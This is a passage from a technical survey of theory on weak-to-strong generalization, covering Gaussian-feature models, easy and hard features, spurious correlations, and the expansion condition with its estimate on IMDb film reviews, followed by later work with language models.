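A more detailed approach is to specify the features of both models and derive the weak model's errors from them. Wu and Sahai assume that the features are Gaussian and that the correct label is the sign of one high-variance feature. The weak model trains on $n$ correct labels and then labels $m$ further examples for the student. Both models are linear classifiers that fit their training labels exactly with the smallest possible weights.

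The sizes follow from exponents that Wu and Sahai choose for each model. In one of their simulations, where $n$ is 50, the exponents give the student 2,500 features, 10 of which vary about 26 times as much as the rest. One of those 10 determines the correct label. The weak model has 239 features, including 7 of the student's 10. The feature that determines the label is among those 7, but in the weak model they vary no more than the other features.

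Wu and Sahai prove that, for suitable exponents, the weak model's accuracy approaches 50% as $n$ grows, while the student's approaches 100%. PGR then approaches 1 even though the weak labels are barely more accurate than random guesses. Below a threshold number of weak labels, the student's accuracy also ends up near 50%. For the simulation above, their formulas predict success with between about 50 and 109 weak labels. The simulated student improved as the number of labels grew, while the weak model stayed close to 50%.

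The proof compares two parts of the student's output on a new input. One part follows the feature that determines the correct label, and the other is unrelated to it. If $R$ is the ratio of their sizes, the student's accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan R$$

This is 53% for $R = 0.1$, 75% for $R = 1$ and 97% for $R = 10$. The weak model's predictions contain a little of the correct feature and a lot of error spread over many other features. The student's version of the correct feature has a much higher variance, so training amplifies it relative to the error.

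A student can also learn from labels that random flips have left barely better than guesses. This result differs because the student could copy its supervisor exactly. Wu and Sahai require this on purpose, noting that it excludes the easier case of independent label noise. They expect the student to start imitating the supervisor once there are many more labels than features, if both models learn by gradient descent. With unlimited labels, the student's advantage would disappear, as in the earlier analysis of linear students.

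It is unclear how closely real models resemble this. Wu and Sahai say that correct answers rarely line up with one high-variance direction in practice, so they expect accuracy to move between intermediate levels instead of jumping from 50% to 100%. In their model, a student with the same features as its supervisor gains nothing, so the result depends entirely on the difference between the two sets of features. Theories with random features, such as Medvedev and colleagues' work on wide networks, also depend on this difference.

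### Easy and hard features

Several results from 2025 and 2026 start with what each model can learn and derive its errors from that. *From Linear to Nonlinear*, for example, uses easy and hard features, and each input has an easy feature, a hard one, or both.

The hard feature can appear with a plus or a minus sign for the same class. A linear weak model gives it a single weight, so a weight that helps with one sign hurts with the other. *From Linear to Nonlinear* proves that any such model is wrong half the time on inputs with only hard features. More training data would not help. The student is a nonlinear network that can learn the two signs separately.

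The student learns the hard feature from inputs that have both the easy and the hard feature, because the weak model labels those correctly by using the easy one. In the simulation, 40% of inputs have only the easy feature, 30% have only the hard one and 30% have both. The weak model should mislabel about half of the inputs with only the hard feature, or about 15% of all inputs, and its measured accuracy was 85.1%. Among the 60% of inputs with the hard feature, a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a clear majority are correct.

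With 20,000 weak labels, the student was almost perfectly accurate on new inputs at its most accurate point, when it still disagreed with many of the wrong labels. The theorem behind this requires inputs with both kinds of feature to outnumber those with only hard features by a large factor, which is a stricter condition than the simulation used.

A test on altered images of handwritten digits gave weaker support. Each image showed two digits side by side, both odd or both even, and the models had to classify the pair as odd or even. The digits from 4 to 9 were almost invisible, which made them the hard feature. Compared with its supervisor, the student was 1.4 points less accurate with 500 labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. This rise and fall in the student's advantage fits the theory, but results varied by up to 4 points between runs.

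Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume a more capable supervisor. Its task is to predict a reward that depends on one direction $\theta$ in the input. Each of its neurons has a weight vector $w_n$ of length 1 that points almost exactly that way:

$$\theta^\top w_n \ge 1-\epsilon$$

The weak model's predictions must also be close to the correct reward on average. The student is given a subspace of dimension $s$ that contains $\theta$, and it can find the direction of $\theta$ from roughly $s^{3/2}$ examples.

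The theorem guarantees that the student learns quickly without losing skills it already had on other tasks, but not that it finds the direction more precisely than the supervisor's errors allow. It therefore does little to explain how a student corrects its supervisor's mistakes, and Awano and Suzuki tested it only on synthetic data.

### Spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but is otherwise unrelated to the answer. If most cows in a set of photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, a model may learn to rely on the background. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study this problem for a weak model and its student. They call inputs that break the pattern, such as a cow on sand, the minority group.

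Let $q_w$ be the minority group's share of the supervisor's training data, $q_s$ its share of the student's training data and $q_t$ its share of the test data. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, the supervisor and student are both linear models that can represent the correct answer, so the supervisor's errors come only from its small, noisy training set. They average these errors over the training sets the supervisor might have had, which is one way to treat the errors as random even though any single trained model's errors are fixed.

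The result is simplest when the student encodes group membership in features unrelated to the supervisor's and has plenty of weak labels. Up to a common factor, the expected squared errors are

$$\text{supervisor: } k + D\,(q_t-q_w)^2, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + D\,(q_s-q_w)^2$$

Here $k$ is at least 2 and grows with the number of group-related features the supervisor uses, and $D$ measures how far apart the two groups are in those features.

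Like a regression line, the supervisor is most reliable near the average of its training data. A student without the supervisor's group features learns the supervisor's answers averaged over the student's own mix of inputs. If that mix matches the one in the supervisor's training data, the group-related errors cancel. The table gives an example with $k = 3$, $D = 50$, a supervisor trained with 40% minority inputs and a balanced test.

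| Minority share in the student's data | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 5.5 |

At 10%, the student does worse than its supervisor, and more weak labels would not help. Even with the same supervisor and equal label accuracy, the student's gain can therefore differ, because it also depends on which inputs the supervisor labels.

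Liu and colleagues tested this on four image datasets with pretrained models, training only the final layer. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, students gained more as their own data became more balanced. When the supervisor had learned from data with few or no minority examples, students gained most from similarly unbalanced data. Their gain shrank as the balance improved, so collecting more balanced inputs for a student could reduce its gain.

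To limit the damage, they retrained students on the examples the students were most confident about, using generalized cross-entropy. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The same loss had not helped Burns and colleagues in preliminary trials, but they had not combined it with selecting confident examples. When the student's data were balanced and the supervisor's were not, selecting confident examples mattered more than the loss.

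These image experiments are the most direct check so far of a theory that derives errors from features. The theory covers only errors that would disappear if the supervisor had enough training data, so the experiments leave out important errors that would persist, such as the word-counting model's mistake about "not bad".

### The assumptions compared

| Assumption | Result that uses it | Random flips | Weak-model errors | Evidence |
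|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors depend only on the true class | Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss | Yes | No | Students predict the supervisor's errors |
| The correct label is the most likely at every input | Priebe and colleagues, for symmetric noise | Yes, below the limit on the flip rate | No, for a fixed model | The error probability is 0 or 1 |
| Errors on different examples are independent | Angluin and Laird's guarantee | Yes | Only if the supervisor counts as fixed | One training run affects all labels |
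| Supervisors err independently | Dawid and Skene's model | Yes, if drawn separately | Usually not | Accurate language models share mistakes |
| The student cannot represent the errors | Exact filtering in linear models | Yes, on new inputs | In part | Students copy some errors and correct others |
| The student's set is convex and contains the correct answer | Charikar and colleagues' bound | Depends on the student | Depends on the student | Convex if only the final layer is trained |
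| Gaussian features, with one that determines the label | Wu and Sahai's theorem | Excluded | Unknown | Simulations only |
| Errors follow from easy and hard features | *From Linear to Nonlinear* | Not covered | Plausible | Simulations and altered digit images |
| Errors follow from group imbalance in small samples | Liu and colleagues' analysis | Not covered | In part | Four image datasets |

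## Expansion, a condition that can be checked on real weak labels

A student that gives similar inputs the same answer cannot easily copy a mistake that its supervisor makes on only some of them. If a mislabelled review has many close paraphrases with correct labels, a student that repeats the mistake will get the paraphrases wrong too. Lang and colleagues build their theory on this idea, using a condition called expansion that concerns how closely wrongly and correctly labelled inputs mix. Unlike class-conditional noise, expansion allows the errors to be a fixed function of the input, so it can describe a real weak model. Researchers can also estimate it from data.

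### Neighbours, robustness and expansion

Every input $x$ has a set of neighbours $\mathcal{N}(x)$. For text, these could be paraphrases of $x$, or all texts whose features lie within some distance of the features of $x$. The theory works with any definition in which $x$ is a neighbour of $x'$ whenever $x'$ is a neighbour of $x$.

The student $f$ is robust if it treats neighbours alike. The probability that it gives a random neighbour of $x$ a different answer is

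$$r(f,x) = P\big(f(x') \neq f(x) \mid x' \in \mathcal{N}(x)\big)$$

If this is zero, the student is fully robust at $x$. For example, a student that classifies "Not bad at all" as positive is fully robust there if it also classifies every paraphrase as positive.

Expansion applies to the inputs of one true class. Let $S^{\text{good}}$ be those that the supervisor labels correctly and $S^{\text{bad}}$ those that it labels wrongly. For a set $U$ of correctly labelled inputs, $\mathcal{N}(U)$ contains all their neighbours. The class satisfies $(c,q)$-expansion if

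$$P\big(\mathcal{N}(U) \mid S^{\text{bad}}\big) > c\,P\big(U \mid S^{\text{good}}\big) \quad \text{whenever } P\big(U \mid S^{\text{good}}\big) > q$$

Suppose a supervisor labels 800 positive reviews correctly and 200 wrongly. A set of 400 correctly labelled reviews is half of the 800. If the set's neighbours include 80 of the 200 wrongly labelled reviews, or 40%, the ratio is $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$. The value of $c$ cannot exceed the lowest such ratio, and the threshold $q$ excludes sets that are too small to matter.

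The theorem requires expansion only for sets that some student of the given type could produce. Each such set consists of the correctly labelled inputs on which that student is both right and robust. The value of $c$ therefore depends on the type of student and the definition of neighbours, as well as on the labels.

### The error bound

Let $\alpha$ be the share of the class that the supervisor mislabels, which must be below one half. Let $D$ be the share on which student and supervisor disagree, and $R$ the share on which the student is not fully robust. Theorem 4.1 of Lang and colleagues gives

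$$\text{student's error} \le D + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,R$$

Without expansion, the best general bound is $D + \alpha$, because the student can be wrong only where it disagrees with its supervisor or where the supervisor is wrong. Expansion lowers this bound by $1.5c\alpha$. The last term accounts for imperfect robustness and is zero for a fully robust student, which leaves $D + \alpha(1-1.5c)$.

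The theorem has two further conditions. The threshold $q$ must be below $\tfrac{3}{4}(1-2\alpha)$, and the share of inputs on which the student either disagrees with the supervisor or is not robust must be at most

$$\frac{1-\alpha+3c\alpha}{4}$$

For example, this limit is about 0.29 when $\alpha = 0.3$ and $c = 0.5$. A student that disagrees with its labels more often than the limit allows does not qualify.

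The proof is short for a fully robust student in a two-class task. Let $g$ be the share of correctly labelled inputs that the student gets right, and $b$ the share of wrongly labelled inputs that it gets right. Because the student is robust, any neighbour of an input in the first group receives the same correct answer. Some of these neighbours have wrong labels, and expansion sets a minimum for how many:

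$$b \ge c\,g$$

The student disagrees with its supervisor when it errs on a correctly labelled input or corrects a wrong label, so

$$D = (1-\alpha)(1-g) + \alpha b$$

The earlier formula for repeated mistakes, with $1-b$ as the share that the student repeats, becomes

$$\text{student's error} = D + \alpha(1-2b)$$

The limit on disagreement guarantees that $g$ is at least three quarters. Then $b$ is at least $\tfrac{3}{4}c$, and the bound follows.

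The inequality $b \ge cg$ also implies that a robust student cannot imitate its supervisor perfectly when $c$ is above zero. A student that kept all the correct labels would have to reject at least a share $c$ of the wrong ones.

Real students are rarely fully robust, so Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that give most neighbours the same answer. If a student answers the two inputs differently in only 2% of neighbouring pairs on average, at most 10% of inputs can have more than 20% of their neighbours answered differently from them. This version requires a stricter form of expansion, which does not count neighbours connected to $U$ by only a small part of the total probability.

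### Scattered errors and whole regions

An invented example shows how the error pattern affects the bound. Suppose the inputs of a class form large groups of neighbours, 30% of the labels are wrong, and a fully robust student gives the same answer for every input in a group.

If the wrong labels are random flips, every group has about 70% correct labels. A student that is right on half the groups is right on about half of the correctly labelled inputs and about half of the wrongly labelled ones, so $c$ is close to 1. If the supervisor instead mislabels every input in 30% of the groups, no wrongly labelled input has a correctly labelled neighbour, and $c$ is 0. In the middle row of the table, half of the errors are random flips and half are in completely mislabelled groups.

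| Wrong labels | $c$ | What the student does | $D$ | Bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 1 | Corrects all errors | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Half scattered, half in whole groups | 0.5 | Corrects the scattered errors | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.15 |
| In whole groups | 0 | Copies its supervisor | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With random flips, the bound is half the supervisor's error rate, even though the student makes no mistakes. When errors fill whole groups, the bound is $D + \alpha$, which is never below the supervisor's own error. A student might still correct these errors if it knows the right answer from pretraining, but the labels of neighbouring inputs wouldn't help.

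The gap between bound and actual error comes from simplification. Lang and colleagues also prove a tighter version, which for a fully robust student is

$$\text{student's error} \le \frac{D - \alpha(2c'-1)}{1-2c'\alpha}, \qquad c' = \frac{c}{1-\alpha+c\alpha}$$

In all three rows, this equals the actual error. When $c = 1$, it becomes $(D-\alpha)/(1-2\alpha)$, which is the earlier formula for disagreement with randomly flipped labels, solved for the student's error. The averaging argument is therefore a special case. Co-training also has $c = 1$ under its usual independence assumption, as in the previous section's example of a review's headline and text.

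### The check on film reviews

Lang and colleagues estimated $c$ on IMDb, a set of film reviews with 25,000 training and 25,000 test examples, half positive and half negative. Their supervisor was the two-word rule from the previous section. If a review contains both words, the rule uses the more frequent one. The rule labels only about 6% of reviews, and among these it mislabels 11% of the negative reviews and 33% of the positive ones.

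The student was a linear classifier using features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers. The researchers trained it five times, each time on a random 80% of the labelled reviews. They used the remaining 20%, also labelled by the rule, to decide when to stop training.

The researchers used paraphrases as neighbours. For example, one negative review describes watching a film as "an incredible burden", and the rule labels it positive. A language model rewrote the review without either of the two words, and GPT-4 then rewrote a sentence to include "horrible". The new version is still negative, and the rule now labels it correctly. To make sure the sentiment had not changed, the researchers discarded paraphrases that a classifier trained on correct labels put in the other class.

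Each trained student then gives one estimate of expansion:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{\text{share of wrongly labelled reviews whose rewritten version is in } U}{\text{share of correctly labelled reviews in } U}$$

Here $U$ is the set of correctly labelled reviews that the student gets right. If the student is right on 90% of the correctly labelled reviews and on 72% of the rewritten ones, the estimate is 0.8. The researchers took the lowest of the five students' estimates.

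| Reviews | Expansion $c$ | Rule's error | Disagreement with rule | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.848 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.497 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The disagreement and the student's error are each the highest value from the five runs. The bounds come from the tighter formula. The simpler one gives bounds of 0.09 for negative reviews and 0.37 for positive ones, which lead to the same conclusions.

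For negative reviews, the bound is below the rule's error, and the student corrected many of the rule's mistakes. For positive reviews, where expansion was weaker, the bound is above the rule's error, and the student's worst run was slightly less accurate than the rule. The student averaged 69.1% across runs on labelled positive reviews, compared with 67.1% for the rule, but the standard deviation between runs was 4.6 points, so this is not a reliable improvement.

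The same study gives an average error of 4.5% for the student on negative reviews. An average can't be higher than the worst run, so this figure and the 0.04 in the table must come from different measurements. The difference is small, but 0.04 is only 0.01 below the bound of 0.05.

A second student, trained on word counts instead of SentenceBERT features, shows why robustness matters. On the labelled reviews, its accuracy matched the rule's in both classes. Replacing "incredible" with "horrible" changes this student's answer, so it is not robust to the paraphrases that the argument depends on. It always answered "negative" on reviews with neither word, and its overall accuracy was 50.1%. The SentenceBERT student reached 81.8% with the same labels and 89.4% when trained on correct ones.

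Most of that 81.8% comes from reviews that the rule did not label at all. Lang and colleagues have a separate bound for these, which depends on how unlabelled inputs connect to both correctly and wrongly labelled ones. The bound allowed errors of up to 37% on negative reviews and 33% on positive ones. In the worst runs, the student's errors were 16% and 29%.

### How far to trust the estimates

The calculated bounds omit the term for inputs at which the student is not robust. In the tighter version, each percentage point of such inputs adds about 0.23 points to the bound for negative reviews. The bound would reach the rule's 11% error only if about a quarter of the negative reviews were non-robust, so the conclusion for this class has some margin.

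Finding the set with the lowest expansion exactly is too hard to compute, so the researchers tried five students instead. Another student might have produced a lower value. For negative reviews, the bound still indicates an improvement unless the true $c$ is below about 0.58. The researchers also generated only one neighbour for each wrongly labelled review, which biases the estimate downward. A review counts as having no neighbour in $U$ if that one paraphrase falls outside $U$, even if other paraphrases would fall inside it.

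The samples were also small, since the rule makes only about 110 mistakes on negative reviews and 165 on positive ones in 25,000 reviews. Lang and colleagues prove that an estimate from a sample is unlikely to exceed the true expansion by much, but the error their bound allows grows with the complexity of the student and shrinks with the number of wrongly labelled inputs. With so few mistakes, a linear classifier on several hundred features is too complex for the guarantee to be useful.

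The direction of expansion also matters. An earlier guarantee by Wei and colleagues (2020) requires the student's mistakes on wrongly labelled inputs to have enough correctly labelled neighbours. In the same notation, the expansion must be above $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$.

| Reviews | Required by the earlier guarantee | Measured in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Positive | 0.49 | 0.32 |

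The earlier result therefore does not apply to the positive reviews, at least with paraphrases as neighbours. The newer theorem requires only some expansion from correctly to wrongly labelled inputs, but a small amount is not enough to show that the student improves.

Defining neighbours more narrowly makes robustness easier to achieve but expansion harder. If all positive reviews counted as neighbours of each other, $c$ would be 1 whatever the supervisor's errors looked like, but a student would be fully robust only if it gave all of those reviews the same answer. A high $c$ is therefore informative only if the student is also robust under the same definition of neighbours. The researchers did not include this robustness in their bounds.

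A more serious limitation is that the supervisor is a rule that looks at only two words, so changing one word is enough to turn a wrongly labelled review into a correctly labelled neighbour. Paraphrasing may correct fewer of a language model's errors. If a plot summary leads the model to mislabel a review, every paraphrase of that summary may do the same, and $c$ would be low. The check also included no randomly flipped labels, so it does not compare the two kinds of error at matched accuracy.

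Finally, the estimate requires correct labels to separate the supervisor's mistakes from its correct answers and to screen the paraphrases. Someone supervising a model more capable than any available labeller would not have these labels. Lang and colleagues present the procedure as a way to test their assumptions, not as a training method.

### Later work with language models

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) adapted the expansion theorem to inputs that have an easy pattern, a hard pattern or both. As in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, the student learns the hard patterns from inputs that have both, which Shin and colleagues call overlap points. In their version of the theorem, expansion connects correctly labelled overlap points to wrongly labelled inputs that have only a hard pattern.

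In their experiments, Shin and colleagues measured the share of overlap points, not $c$. They used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 19 datasets and trained only a linear classifier on Llama's internal features. To find overlap points without correct labels, they assumed that the weak model is unsure about inputs with only a hard pattern. Among the remaining inputs, they chose those whose features were most similar to those of the uncertain inputs. They then varied the share of overlap points in the student's training data from 0% to 100%.

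Students generally became more accurate as the share of overlap points rose. Some did worse than their supervisor when there were few overlap points, and some came close to the strong ceiling when there were many. This fits the theory, but the labels probably became more accurate too, because replacing inputs on which the weak model is unsure with inputs on which it is confident should remove wrong labels as well as add overlap points. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of where the errors fall.

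*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea to choose training data for a model that judges steps of biological reasoning. A typical problem is to determine whether reducing the activity of one gene affects another. The weak labels come partly from language-model judges and partly from tests of whether a model can reach the correct final answer from a given step. The paper's theory uses a softer form of expansion, in which each label has a probability of being correct instead of belonging to a good or bad set.

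Since correct labels for the steps are not available, Chan and colleagues score each step by how much the supervisors agree on it, and then average the scores of its 20 nearest neighbours. But if all the supervisors mislabel some kind of step in the same way, both scores are high for those steps, even though expansion there would be close to zero because the wrongly labelled steps have no correctly labelled neighbours. The scores therefore reveal scattered disagreements more easily than the shared, systematic errors that a student is most likely to inherit.

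*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) studies robustness, the other property the theorem relies on. It examines Llama 3 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, with labels from a language model given examples in its prompt. It tracks how often the student corrects wrong labels during training and estimates how strongly the student's output reacts to small changes in the input. The estimate is approximate because the exact sensitivity is too hard to compute for a large language model. Low sensitivity makes it more plausible that a student treats neighbouring inputs alike, but it does not show whether wrongly labelled inputs have correctly labelled neighbours.

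A limited search of preprints up to October 2026 found no study that measures $c$ for labels from a language model. The only direct measurements it found were the IMDb estimates for a two-word rule.
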